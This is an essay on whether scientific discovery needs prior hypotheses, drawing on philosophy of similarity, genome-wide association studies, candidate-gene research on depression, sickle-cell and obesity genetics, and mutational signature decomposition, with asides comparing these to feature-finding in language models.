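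### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem about classification that seems to imply that a duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as two swans resemble each other. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling.

Suppose there are n distinct objects. Each predicate is true of some set of these objects, and predicates that are true of the same set count as one. Each object is either in or out of a set, so there are 2ⁿ possible predicates, including one that is true of every object and one that is true of none. A predicate is true of two particular objects only if both are in its set. Each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out, so every pair of objects shares the same number of predicates, 2ⁿ⁻².

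With four birds there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates. Let A and B be swans, C a duck and D a goose:

| Predicates true of | Swans A and B | Swan A and duck C |
|---|---|---|
| Both birds | AB, ABC, ABD, ABCD | AC, ABC, ACD, ABCD |
| Only the first | A, AC, AD, ACD | A, AB, AD, ABD |
| Only the second | B, BC, BD, BCD | C, BC, CD, BCD |
| Neither | (no birds), C, D, CD | (no birds), B, D, BD |

Every cell has four entries. The two birds in a pair share four of the twelve predicates that are true of at least one of them. Blumson points out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that this proportion is one third for any finite n.

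It is hard to say what makes a predicate simple, so we can't easily dismiss most of these predicates as silly and count only simple ones such as "swan" or "white". Take a white swan, a black swan and a black duck. If we describe them by "swan" and "white", the black duck shares one thing with the black swan, that neither is white, and nothing with the white swan. Suppose we replace "white" with an invented word, "matched", which is true of white swans and of anything that is neither white nor a swan. "Swan" and "matched" together carry the same information as "swan" and "white", since we can work out from them whether a bird is white. But the black duck now shares one thing with the white swan, that both are matched, and nothing with the black swan.

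This resembles Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word that applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things otherwise. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the two puzzles as examples of the same dependence on language.

Some philosophers try to avoid this result by denying that contrived predicates correspond to real properties. David Armstrong, for example, accepted "and" properties but rejected "or" properties. Blumson shows that this fails too, using an argument from John Bacon. Suppose a thing has properties a and b. Then it also has the property "a and b". But a is logically equivalent to "a, or both a and b", which is an "or" property of the kind Armstrong rejects. The only way to avoid this is for a and b to be the same property, so nothing can have more than one property. Two different things then have no properties in common, and every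 pair is again equally similar, with a similarity of zero.

Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but weight them differently. Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, while Goodman thought that a property's importance depends on us.

Clustering is the automatic sorting of items into groups by similarity. The theorem rules it out only when it is done without any weighting of predicates, and no working program does it that way. A clustering program starts with a list of measurements and a formula for distance, which already weight some predicates more than others. Even the choice of units can matter. If a program compares birds by weight and wingspan, recording weight in grams instead of kilograms can make weight dominate the result.

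Some weightings can still be better than others. If birds grouped by their skeletons also turn out to have similar DNA, the grouping has captured something that nobody put into it. The weighting also doesn't have to come from a hypothesis about the items. In a neural network, later layers respond more strongly to some differences between activations than to others. This provides a weighting, though a standard sparse autoencoder makes little use of it.

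### The case for collecting first

The modern argument for starting from data comes largely from biology. Kell and Oliver (2004), in *Here is the evidence, now what is the hypothesis?*, objected to dismissing research proposals as "fishing expeditions" for testing no hypothesis. They defined a hypothesis as a specific proposition about how a system behaves that leads to a prediction an experiment can check. They agreed that nobody collects data without any ideas, but thought much good science had begun without a hypothesis in this sense.

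Their best example is from Oliver's own work. When researchers sequenced a whole chromosome of baker's yeast, they found about five times as many genes on it as classical genetics had. Whole-genome sequencing showed that earlier work had missed roughly 40% of the genes in well-studied organisms. Oliver had no specific hypothesis when he started, and told audiences only that he expected to find the unexpected.

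This shows that a survey can find things that decades of targeted experiments missed. But Kell and Oliver attribute the missing genes partly to measurement. Classical geneticists looked for yes-or-no results, such as whether a colony grew, so they probably missed genes whose loss only slowed the yeast's growth a little. A survey with the same yes-or-no test would have missed them too. The sequencers also needed background theory to find genes in their data, because they had to know the genetic code to tell which stretches of DNA could encode a protein.

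In *Hypothesis-Free?*, the cell biologist Steven Wiley argues that all biological research depends on hypotheses, even if only implicit ones. For example, researchers use genome sequences by hypothesising about how genes are related through evolution. Kell and Oliver could accept this, because the hypotheses in Wiley's example come after the data. They see research as a cycle in which scientists form hypotheses from data and use them to design new experiments, and they claim only that scientists can start with either data or hypotheses.

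Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, made the far stronger claim in *The End of Theory* (2008) that with enough data, correlation would replace causation and science could progress without models or mechanistic explanations. His main example was Google, which ranked web pages by the links between them without knowing why one page was better than another.

Google's founders did have a theory, though. They assumed that a link to a page is a kind of recommendation, and the ranking became less reliable once people began creating links to manipulate it. A correlation is enough for prediction only while whatever produces it stays the same, and knowing when that will change requires some understanding of the cause.

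Large data sets also contain many meaningless correlations. Measuring 20,000 genes gives about 200 million pairs to compare. If a test wrongly reports a connection for one in a thousand unconnected pairs, it will report about 200,000 connections even if none exist. Peter Coveney, Edward Dougherty and Roger Highfield argued in *Big data need big theory too* (2016) that biology had come to neglect theory, and that more data would not make up for this. Stricter tests can remove most of the chance findings, but they can't show which of the remaining correlations are causal.

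### Point and counterpoint in cancer research

In 2010 *Nature* published a pair of short essays by the cancer researchers Robert Weinberg and Todd Golub. Weinberg argued for putting hypotheses first. He conceded that measuring the activity of many genes at once had shown some cancers to be several diseases with different mechanisms. But he thought that sequencing whole tumour genomes had produced only modest returns for its cost: a handful of new cancer genes and a general measure of how unstable tumour genomes are. Researchers still did not agree on how many mutations it takes to create a human tumour. Weinberg was even less impressed by the huge diagrams of signals within cells, nicknamed "hairballs", which had yielded few insights into why cells behave as they do.

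Much of his essay is about money. He asked whether one large project was worth losing 20 or 30 small ones, and feared that young scientists would leave the field. This part of the argument is now the most dated, as Weinberg half expected, because sequencing soon became far cheaper. Ratti (2015), in *The Context of Discovery of Data-Driven Biology*, puts the cost of the Human Genome Project at about two billion dollars and of sequencing a genome in 2014 at a few thousand. The complaint about hairballs does not depend on price, and it applies equally to a list of millions of latents.

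Golub's essay was more conciliatory than its title, "Data first". As Ratti quotes him, Golub wanted hypothesis-driven experiments to remain central, but regarded unbiased surveys of cancer genomes as an unprecedented source of new ideas. Ratti concludes that the two camps differ more over what they value than over how discovery works. Researchers who work with large data sets tend to value generality, such as a pattern that holds across thousands of tumours, while traditional molecular biologists value depth, such as a detailed account of one mechanism.

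Weinberg also considered one method, which he called a blend of old and new, remarkably productive. Researchers switch off many genes, one after another, to see which ones affect a cancer cell. They don't know which genes they will find, but they know exactly what change in the cell they are looking for.

### Experiments without a guess

Historians of science have found that experimenters often work this way. In 1997 Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian independently described what they called exploratory experiments. The experimenter varies many conditions systematically to find out which ones matter and what regularities hold, usually because the subject has no theory yet, or none that researchers trust.

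Exploratory experiments can supply the concepts needed to state a hypothesis, as Charles Dufay's research on electricity did in the 1730s. Dufay rubbed many materials and recorded what they attracted and repelled. Rubbed glass repelled a piece of gold leaf that had touched it. Dufay expected rubbed resin to repel the leaf too, but the resin attracted it. He concluded that there were two kinds of electricity, one produced by glass and the other by resin, and that like kinds repel while unlike kinds attract. His results had looked irregular because he had been using one word, "electrified", for two different conditions.

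Burian's example was Jean Brachet, a Belgian embryologist who spent years staining cells to see where they contained DNA and RNA. Brachet found that cells making a lot of protein were rich in RNA, long before anyone knew how RNA helps make protein.

Laura Franklin extended the idea to modern instruments in 2005. A narrow instrument measures one or a few things, so a scientist needs a good guess about where to point it. A wide instrument, such as a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes, makes the guess less necessary. In 1998, for example, Paul Spellman and colleagues tracked nearly every yeast gene as the cells divided and identified about 800 whose activity rose and fell with the cycle. They didn't need to guess which genes these would be, but they chose to study the cycle, and to look for genes whose activity followed it, because of what biologists already knew about cell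 division.

Maureen O'Malley added another case in 2007. Researchers sequencing DNA from ocean microbes, most of which nobody can grow in a laboratory, found a bacterial gene that resembled the gene for a known light-sensitive protein. When they put it into laboratory bacteria, it produced a protein that used light to pump protons out of the cell. This revealed a widespread way for marine bacteria to harvest sunlight. Nobody had been looking for it, but the researchers could recognise it only by comparing it with a protein biologists already understood and then testing their guess about what it did.

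Ratti borrows a distinction from C. Kenneth Waters that covers these cases. In a theory-driven experiment, scientists design the set-up to produce a specific effect that a theory predicts. In a theory-informed experiment, they use theory to decide what is worth measuring but don't expect a particular result.

### Searching by elimination

As Ratti describes it, data-driven biology looks much like Bacon's tables. In cancer genomics, researchers start by assuming that mutations acquired during life drive the disease. They then treat every such mutation in the tumour samples as a candidate cause, which gives them thousands of hypotheses at once without having to think of each one.

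The researchers next eliminate most of the candidates. A mutation that helps a tumour grow should appear in more patients than chance would produce, so they estimate the background mutation rate and set aside mutations that are no more common than that. They also drop genes with no known connection to processes involved in cancer. They use databases to find out what each remaining gene does, so that they can say more specifically how it is involved in the disease.

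Laboratory tests come last. In one of Ratti's examples, researchers sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 15 stomach tumours and ended up with a few candidate genes, including *FAT4*. When they silenced *FAT4* in cultured cells, the cells multiplied, migrated and invaded more. This is good evidence that the gene normally restrains cancer, although it leaves most of the mechanism unexplained.

Elimination can fail if the true answer was never on the list, which philosophers call the problem of unconceived alternatives. It can also fail because the filters are too strict. A mutation that looks unremarkable in 100 patients may stand out in 1,000. The filter for known cancer processes is more troubling, because it removes the genes that could reveal an unknown process. It makes the final list more reliable but less likely to include unexpected genes, and finding those was the main reason to do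 an unbiased survey.

### What the algorithm has to assume

Wolfgang Pietsch defends data-intensive science more directly. His *Aspects of Theory-Ladenness in Data-Intensive Science* (2015) examines two common algorithms, classification trees and non-parametric regression. Given the records of 1,000 patients, a classification tree algorithm tries every recorded variable, finds the one that best separates the sick from the healthy, splits the patients by that variable, and repeats the process within each group. Non-parametric regression fits a curve to data without assuming in advance that the curve has a particular shape, such as a straight line.

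Pietsch argues that both algorithms are theory-laden only externally, meaning that it takes theory to frame the question and choose the variables. They would be internally theory-laden if they also required assumptions about which variables cause which, but they reach causal conclusions by comparing cases instead. If two patients are alike in every relevant way except that one smokes, and only the smoker falls ill, then smoking made the difference.

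*Causal Inference from Big Data?* (Galli, 2023) sets out two conditions for this reasoning. The data must include every variable that might be causally relevant, and there must be enough observations to cover all the relevant combinations of their values. Data from Semmelweis's hospital would have failed the first condition, because nobody recorded what the doctors had touched. One must also already know a good deal about the subject to know that a list of possible causes is complete.

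A neural network comes much closer to meeting the first condition than a hospital does, because researchers can record everything one layer passes to the next. The second condition is harder to meet, as in the earlier example where French appeared only in contracts. Researchers can write French text that isn't legal, but first they have to suspect that the model treats French and legal language separately.

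Sabina Leonelli has studied how data get from the laboratory that produced them to the people who reuse them. Database curators select the data, label them with standard terms and record how the original researchers made the measurements. The standard terms let someone who works on mice find results from plants. Funding, technology and laboratories' willingness to share influence which data the curators select. The labels also contain theory. In *Philosophy of Biology*, Leonelli argues that even loosely defined biological concepts belong to some broader view of how nature works. Someone who searches a database for patterns may therefore rediscover the categories that its curators used.

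Leonelli doesn't see curation as a reason to distrust shared data, since almost nobody outside the original laboratory could use the data without it. The danger is greater when users forget that the data have been curated.

### The theory-free ideal

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2024) uses the term "theory-free ideal" for the belief that science should minimize the influence of theory. Andrews argues that machine learning has revived this old ideal, that no use of machine learning achieves it, and that pursuing it leads to bad science.

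One of Andrews's two main examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers used a great deal of biology. They gave it the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. They also built penalties for physically implausible bonds into its training.

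Research on gene activity in single cells provides the contrasting example. Researchers often compress high-dimensional measurements into a flat map and look for groups of cells by eye. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter found in 2021 that this compression badly distorts the distances between cells. They arranged the same data in arbitrary shapes, including a flower and an elephant, and these preserved the important relationships at least as well as the standard maps did. Andrews calls the practice "intuition laundering", because researchers can read what they like into a map and then present the map as evidence for it.

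The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two tasks differ in more than the amount of theory. AlphaFold's designers could check its predictions against many protein structures that other scientists had determined experimentally, but nobody had an equivalent list of the true groups of cells. AlphaFold's success may owe as much to that feedback as to the biology built into it, and most searches for features in language models also lack such feedback. AlphaFold also succeeded at predicting protein structures, but it did not by itself explain how proteins fold.

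Andrews also rejects the idea of a sliding scale between theory-driven and data-driven inference, because all inference from data depends on prior concepts. That seems right, but scientists can still assume more or less about the particular thing they are studying. AlphaFold's designers built in general facts about chemical bonds and evolution without having to guess the shape of each new protein. The example supports using rich background theory, but it doesn't support the view that a search needs a hypothesis about the particular thing being studied.

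### The gorilla in the data

The biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher argued in *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020) that a local hypothesis can do harm. They gave students a made-up data set listing the body mass index and one day's step count of 1,786 people. Some students had to test specific hypotheses, for instance that men and women differ in their average number of steps. The others only had to say what they could conclude from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla.

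Students without a hypothesis had 4.8 times the odds of finding the gorilla as students given one, but the study had only 33 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Students with a hypothesis probably missed it more often because they could compare two averages without drawing a plot, and had little reason to keep looking once they had answered the assigned question.

Teppo Felin and colleagues replied in 2021 that data have no meaning until someone approaches them with a question or an expectation, so hypotheses make discovery possible. The gorilla partly supports their argument, because only people who knew what a gorilla looks like could have recognised it. But that is background knowledge, and the successful students did not need to guess beforehand that the data contained a gorilla.

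The experiment didn't test the main risk of open-ended searching, which is finding patterns that aren't there. Yanai and Lercher planted a gorilla-shaped pattern that nobody could mistake for chance. A fuller test would also give students scrambled data and count how often each group reported a discovery. The students with no hypothesis might well have made more false discoveries too, since they were free to try many more comparisons.

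Both sides could accept that some background theory is necessary, and experiments can address their remaining disagreement. In one experiment, two groups of scientists would study the same problem with the same background knowledge. One group would examine only what it had reason to suspect, and the other would examine everything it could measure. The scientists would then use new data to check how many of each group's findings were real. Repeating the comparison with more or less background knowledge would show how much a search needs. Geneticists came close to running the first comparison when they went from testing suspected genes to scanning whole genomes.

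## Did genome-wide searches do better than educated guesses?

Until the mid-2000s, geneticists searching for the inherited causes of a disease usually had to guess where to look, because measuring DNA was expensive. They picked a candidate gene, one they had a biological reason to suspect, and checked whether patients carried a particular version of it more often than healthy people did.

The favourite candidate gene for depression was *SLC6A4*, which codes for a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between brain cells. Many antidepressants block this protein. A stretch of DNA that helps control the gene comes in a short and a long version, which laboratories could tell apart cheaply. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. By 2018 the paper had more than 8,000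 citations.

*The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 review, reported that almost 200 genes had been tested. Even analyses that pooled many earlier studies gave conflicting results on whether the serotonin gene had any effect.

### A million tests at once

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, doesn't require researchers to choose a gene first. People commonly differ by a single letter of DNA at millions of places in the genome. Researchers measure several hundred thousand of these variants, infer many of the others, and test each one separately to see whether one version is more common among patients.

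The usual standard of evidence in a single test is a p-value below 0.05, which a variant with no effect will reach one time in twenty. A million such variants would therefore produce about 50,000 false hits. To prevent this, geneticists divide the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

The expected number of false hits in the whole study is then 0.05, so the chance of getting any is at most 5%. The million is a rough estimate of the number of independent tests, which is smaller than the number of common variants because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together.

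A threshold this strict requires very large samples. In a 2018 scan of 135,458 people with depression, Naomi Wray and colleagues found that the variant with the clearest signal changed the odds of depression by only about 4%. Detecting an effect of that size four times out of five takes about 34,100 people at the ordinary threshold and, by the standard formula, about 170,000 at the genome-wide one. The early scans were far smaller, so searching without a hypothesis achieved little until the samples grew. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, a 2015 review, concluded that scans had done no better than candidate genes at clearly identifying variants for depression.

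### Retesting the old guesses

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the historical candidates in large enough samples. They searched the literature and found 18 genes that researchers had studied in connection with depression at least ten times. For 16 of these, most studies had focused on one variant. They registered their analysis plan in advance, then tested the 16 variants in data on 621,214 people. They used eight measures of depression, including diagnosis, severity and number of episodes, and checked whether the variants mattered more for people who had suffered trauma or poverty.

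Their threshold was 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which is extremely lenient by genome-wide standards. One variant, in the gene *COMT*, passed this threshold, but its effect on current depression severity was tiny. Of about 120 tests of this kind, about 0.4 would pass by chance on average, so one pass is unremarkable. None of the interactions with trauma or poverty passed, including the one Caspi had made famous. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly connected to depression than other genes.

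Border and colleagues simulated the effect of measuring depression crudely, which defenders of candidate genes had blamed for the failure of large studies to find the effects. Even if coin tosses had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, a sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed effects large enough for the small studies to detect. The data also showed the expected effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by about 66%.

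The researchers also tested the 16 strongest regions from a genome-wide scan of other people against lifetime diagnosis in the British part of the sample. Three passed the 0.003 threshold, within the range of two to seven they had expected given the small effects. None of the 16 candidate variants passed on the same measure.

Candidate-gene studies did poorly only partly because researchers guessed which genes to test. In the 2000s, the median study of gene–environment interactions had 345 participants, and 96% of studies of new interactions reported significant results, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them. Small samples and selective publication explain most of that gap. With 100,000 patients and a strict significance threshold, candidate-gene researchers would have made few false claims, but they would also have found very little, because they were testing the wrong genes.

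### What the scans of depression find

*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (Adams et al., 2025) compared 688,808 people who had depression with about 4.4 million who did not. It found 697 associations in 635 regions of the genome, nearly half of them new. A score that adds up a person's risk variants accounts for 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression among people of European ancestry. Twin studies estimate the total genetic contribution at about 37%.

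One of Border's 18 candidate genes, *DRD2*, had the strongest association of 18,737 genes when Adams and colleagues combined the signals across each gene. *DRD2* encodes a receptor for the chemical messenger dopamine. The chance that the top gene would be among 18 picked at random is about one in a thousand. The evidence for *DRD2* is not conclusive, because one method for choosing between genes in the same region slightly favoured its neighbour, *NCAM1*. But the associations as a whole were also disproportionately in genes that encode the targets of antidepressants. The theory behind the candidates may have been roughly right about the kind of biology involved but far too vague to identify individual genes and variants.

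The scan also did not establish which genes are responsible. Three strict methods for linking variants to genes produced 308 high-confidence associations, but only 15 genes had support from more than one method.

The results also depend on what researchers count as depression. Gray (2026), in *Scientists Studied DNA From 100,000 Depressed Teens*, describes a newer scan of 106,684 people whose depression began in adolescence or early adulthood. It found 66 variants in 19 regions. Of the 56 genes that further analysis highlighted, 38 appeared to differ from the findings for depression across the lifespan. A scan that combines all ages can't reveal this difference, so researchers first had to suspect that age of onset mattered.

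### From an unexpected hit to a treatment

The best example of a scan leading to an explanation comes from sickle-cell disease. People with the disease have a mutation in the gene for adult haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The altered protein forms stiff fibres that deform the cells, which then block small blood vessels and cause severe pain. Fetuses make a different haemoglobin, which the mutation doesn't affect, and production mostly switches to the adult kind after birth. Doctors had long known that patients who keep making some fetal haemoglobin have milder disease, but not what controlled the switch.

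In *A QTL influencing F cell production maps to a gene* (2007), Menzel, Garner and colleagues scanned the genomes of healthy people with unusually many or unusually few red cells containing fetal haemoglobin. They needed only 179 people because they chose them from the top and bottom 5%. They found three regions, two of which were already known from family studies. The third contained *BCL11A*, a gene that biologists knew well from immune cells and brain development but had no reason to connect with haemoglobin. *Genome-wide association study shows BCL11A associated with persistent fetal hemoglobin* (2008) found the same association in a scan of 4,305 Sardinians.

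An association doesn't show whether the gene raises or lowers fetal haemoglobin, or whether a neighbouring gene is responsible. *Human fetal hemoglobin expression is regulated by the developmental stage-specific repressor BCL11A* (Sankaran et al., 2008) reported that people with the version linked to high fetal haemoglobin had less *BCL11A* activity. When the researchers reduced that activity in the cells that develop into adult red cells, the cells made more fetal haemoglobin, so *BCL11A* normally keeps it switched off. In later experiments, inactivating the gene reversed sickle-cell disease in mice.

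This did not yet provide a safe treatment, because the immune system and the brain also need *BCL11A*. The solution came from the variants' location in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts a gene's activity. This enhancer works only in developing red cells. *Breaking enhancers to gain insights into developmental defects* describes how researchers found its critical DNA letters. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make small cuts all along the enhancer and measured how each cut changed the amount of fetal haemoglobin. Like the gene-by-gene screens that Weinberg praised, this was a search for an unknown cause of a known effect, but within a short stretch of DNA.

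The resulting therapy, exa-cel, does not change the sickle mutation. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, cut the enhancer, and return the cells after chemotherapy has cleared space in the bone marrow. According to *Emerging Therapies for Sickle Cell Disease*, 29 of the 30 patients researchers could evaluate went at least 12 months without a severe pain crisis, and regulators in Britain and the United States have approved the treatment. *Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies* reports a later analysis of 46 patients in which the crises stopped in 90% and fetal haemoglobin rose above 40% of the total. The trials excluded people with advanced organ damage, so it is less clear how well the treatment would work for them.

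*BCL11A* is an atypical hit. It accounted for about 15% of the variation in the trait Menzel and colleagues measured. *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* notes that the three main regions together explain up to half of the inherited variation in fetal haemoglobin, which is unusual for a genome-wide study. Before the scan, biologists already understood the disease well, so they knew that fetal haemoglobin was worth measuring and which cells to experiment on.

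### A gene with the wrong name

In 2007, scans for obesity found a strong association with variants in a gene that researchers named *FTO*, for "fat mass and obesity associated". The variants lie in introns, parts of the gene that a cell cuts out before using its instructions to make a protein. They therefore don't alter the FTO protein, but they could change how much of it cells make.

Experiments in mice seemed to support the obvious guess that *FTO* affects weight, but they left open whether the human variants work through that gene. *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression and BMI* recounts that changing *FTO* activity in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates appetite, altered how much mice ate. Mice with less *FTO* activity throughout the body had less fat.

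Later work showed that the DNA containing the variants physically contacts a distant gene, *IRX3*. Melina Claussnitzer and colleagues traced a mechanism in 2015. *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans* (Laber and Cox, 2015) explains that the team identified one of 89 candidate variants as causal, a change from the letter T to C. A protein called ARID5B can attach to the DNA when the T is present and reduce the activity of *IRX3* and a related gene, *IRX5*. It can't attach properly when the T is replaced by C, so both genes become more active, and developing fat cells tend to store energy instead of burning it as heat.

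Even this account is not settled. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* reports that *IRX3* pushes fat cells toward burning energy, the opposite of what Claussnitzer's account implies. Other researchers place at least part of the effect in the hypothalamus. But *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* found that human fat cells with the risk version have a lower capacity to produce heat, as Claussnitzer's account predicts.

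The two cases differed in how much researchers knew before the scan:

| After the scan | *BCL11A* | *FTO* region |
|---|---|---|
| Gene the variants act on | The one they lie in | *IRX3* and *IRX5*, which are far away |
| Cells that matter | Developing red cells, known in advance | Fat cells, brain cells or both |
| What researchers can measure in a dish | Fetal haemoglobin itself | Heat production and fat storage, as stand-ins for body weight |
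| Strongest test of the mechanism | Editing patients' cells, which stopped most crises | Experiments on cells and mice, some of which conflict |

None of the entries in this table came from the scans. To find the gene, researchers had to measure gene activity in the right cells or map which pieces of DNA touch each other. To find the direction of the effect, they had to change the gene or the variant and observe the result. The name *FTO* resembles an automatic label for a latent, because both are based on whatever lies nearest the signal.

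### What a scan takes for granted

A genome-wide scan doesn't require a guess about serotonin or haemoglobin, but it relies on a good deal of knowledge about genetics. Parents pass on chromosomes in long pieces, so neighbouring variants stay together for many generations. A few hundred thousand measured variants can therefore stand in for millions. For the same reason, a hit identifies a region rather than a cause, as with the 89 variants in *FTO*. When Adams and colleagues tried to narrow down the possible variants in 564 regions, they got to ten or fewer in 224 of them.

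Scans also require a correction for ancestry. If a scan for chopstick use includes people from China and Sweden, any variant more common in China will appear to be linked to chopstick use. Researchers therefore calculate the main ways participants' genomes differ overall and adjust for them in every test. A weak correction leaves false hits, which can have tiny p-values because the groups really do differ in both the variant and the trait.

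A scan can only find variants that researchers have measured or can infer. The standard measurements do not directly cover the short and long versions of the serotonin gene's control region, so Border and colleagues inferred them from nearby variants, using a smaller group of people for whom they had both kinds of data. Most measurement chips also reflect the variants common in Europeans. *The genetic dissection of fetal haemoglobin persistence in sickle cell disease* describes a scan of 1,006 Nigerian patients that used a set of variants chosen for African populations and found three new regions as well as *BCL11A*. The European-trained score for depression was not associated with depression in the largest group of African ancestry that Adams and colleagues tested.

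These assumptions are better established than those behind a sparse autoencoder. Geneticists had studied inheritance for a century before the first scans, and could check for blocks and ancestry without knowing anything about depression. They also know that a disease doesn't change the DNA a person was born with, which rules out reverse causation, a common reason correlations mislead. Nobody has comparable independent evidence that a language model's features are sparse.

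### Thousands of true hits

Even if every hit is real, the list may not explain much. Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard raised this worry in 2017 with their omnigenic model. They had noticed that the variants associated with traits such as height and schizophrenia are spread over most of the genome, though one would expect them to cluster in genes with an obvious role. According to *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization*, most stretches of 100,000 letters of DNA seem to contribute to height.

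The model divides genes into core genes, which act directly on a trait, and peripheral genes, which affect it only by slightly changing the activity of core genes. Genes in a cell regulate one another through dense networks, so nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue is at least peripheral. *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* reports a proposed ratio of 100 or more active genes for every core gene.

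Suppose, for example, that a trait has 100 core genes and 10,000 peripheral ones, and that variants in a peripheral gene have one fifth the effect of those in a core gene. A variant's contribution to the variation between people depends on the square of its effect, so each peripheral gene contributes 1/25 as much as a core gene. If each core gene contributes 1 unit, the core genes contribute 100 units and the peripheral genes contribute 10,000/25 = 400. Four fifths of the inherited variation then comes from genes that reveal little about how the trait works, and as samples grow, most of the new hits will be in those genes.

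Each of these variants could still be a cause in Woodward's sense, since changing it would change the trait a little. But ten thousand small causes, each acting through a long chain of other genes, would not give anyone understanding in de Regt's sense.

*Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* describes critics who say that the model underestimates biological complexity and that research should not focus only on core genes. Alternatively, a disease such as diabetes may involve many genes because it combines several processes, each with its own genes. In *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, Pritchard and his co-authors accept that this happens but doubt that it is enough to explain the number of genes, because even the blood level of a single substance, urate, depends on a huge number of variants.

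Weak signals can also be informative together when no single one is. Adams and colleagues found that their associations were concentrated in genes active in certain neurons, including excitatory neurons of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. To find this pattern, they needed separate measurements of gene activity in each cell type. The result is far from explaining a mechanism, but it helps researchers choose which cells to study.

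The omnigenic model is an explanatory theory that came out of the scans. It explains why the hits are so scattered, and it implies that the largest effects should point to core genes more often than smaller ones do. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* offers some support. For urate, testosterone and the growth-promoting hormone IGF-1, many of the strongest signals were near genes with a known role in making, transporting or regulating the substance, alongside thousands of weak signals. The researchers chose these traits because biologists already knew many of the core genes and could recognise them among the hits, whereas nobody has a comparable list of core genes for depression.

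## Can automatic decomposition of biological data find real causes?

A genome-wide scan tests one variant at a time, whereas dictionary learning must separate a mixture into parts that nobody has identified beforehand. Cancer researchers have much the same problem with the mutations in a tumour, but they can sometimes check their answer by exposing cells to a suspected cause.

Cells acquire mutations throughout life, and different kinds of damage leave different patterns. According to *Mutation signatures of carcinogen exposure*, many lung tumours contain mutations from tobacco smoke, the cell's own enzymes, ageing and processes nobody has identified. The 2014 review *Mutational signatures* notes that the combined pattern usually resembles none of the separate ones. An algorithm can still separate them by comparing many tumours in which their proportions differ. In *Deciphering Signatures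 of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer*, Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues (2013) treated this as blind source separation, the problem of recovering several voices from recordings in which they overlap.

### Ninety-six kinds of mutation

The most common mutations replace one letter of DNA with another. The letters come in pairs, C with G and T with A, so researchers describe every change by what happened to the C or the T. That leaves six possible changes, such as C to A. The letters on either side also matter, because many kinds of damage occur more often next to particular letters. With four possible letters on each side, there are 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 types of mutation.

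Researchers count the mutations of each type in each tumour and put the counts in a table, M, with 96 rows and one column per tumour. They then look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

M ≈ P × E

Each column of P is a mutational signature, a list of 96 proportions that add up to one. E holds the exposures, the number of mutations each signature contributed to each tumour. The researchers choose the number of signatures, usually after trying several, and the algorithm adjusts P and E to bring their product closer to M.

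The algorithm, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in either table. This fits the biology, because a source of damage can add mutations to a genome but cannot remove them. The mutations from two sources also add up, at least roughly. The corresponding assumption for a language model, the linear representation hypothesis, is less certain.

The list of 96 types is a choice. COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026), the standard catalogue, states that small insertions and deletions have no naturally limited set of types, and uses a compiled list of 83.

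The number of signatures has grown with the data. *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers* (Nik-Zainal and colleagues, 2012) found five, though Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues later judged that 21 genomes were too few to recover the fifth reliably. In 2013, a larger study by Alexandrov's group found 21 signatures in 7,042 tumours, according to *Mutational Signatures in Gastric Cancer and Their Clinical Implications*. *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer* (Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues, 2020) analysed almost 85 million mutations from 4,645 whole genomes and 19,184 exomes, which cover only the protein-coding DNA. It found 49 signatures of single-letter changes and 32 of other kinds. Some were new, and others came from splitting signatures that had appeared as one in smaller samples.

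### Two answers that fit equally well

A perfect fit does not guarantee the right signatures. Suppose there were only three types of mutation, and two tumours had these counts:

tumour 1 = (40, 20, 40)

tumour 2 = (60, 20, 20)

Perhaps two processes were at work, with signatures (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8). Fifty mutations from each give the first tumour's counts, and 75 from the first process plus 25 from the second give the second tumour's. But the signatures (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) also give both tumours' counts, with 100 mutations from a single signature in each. Both pairs fit with zero error, so a better algorithm would not help choose between them. Favouring sparse answers would select the second pair, which needs only one signature per tumour, whether or not it was the true one.

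A third tumour, with counts (80, 20, 0), rules out the second pair:

| Tumour | Mutations from (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8) | Mutations from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 20, 40) | 50 and 50 | 100 and 0 |
| (60, 20, 20) | 75 and 25 | 0 and 100 |
| (80, 20, 0) | 100 and 0 | −100 and 200, which is impossible |

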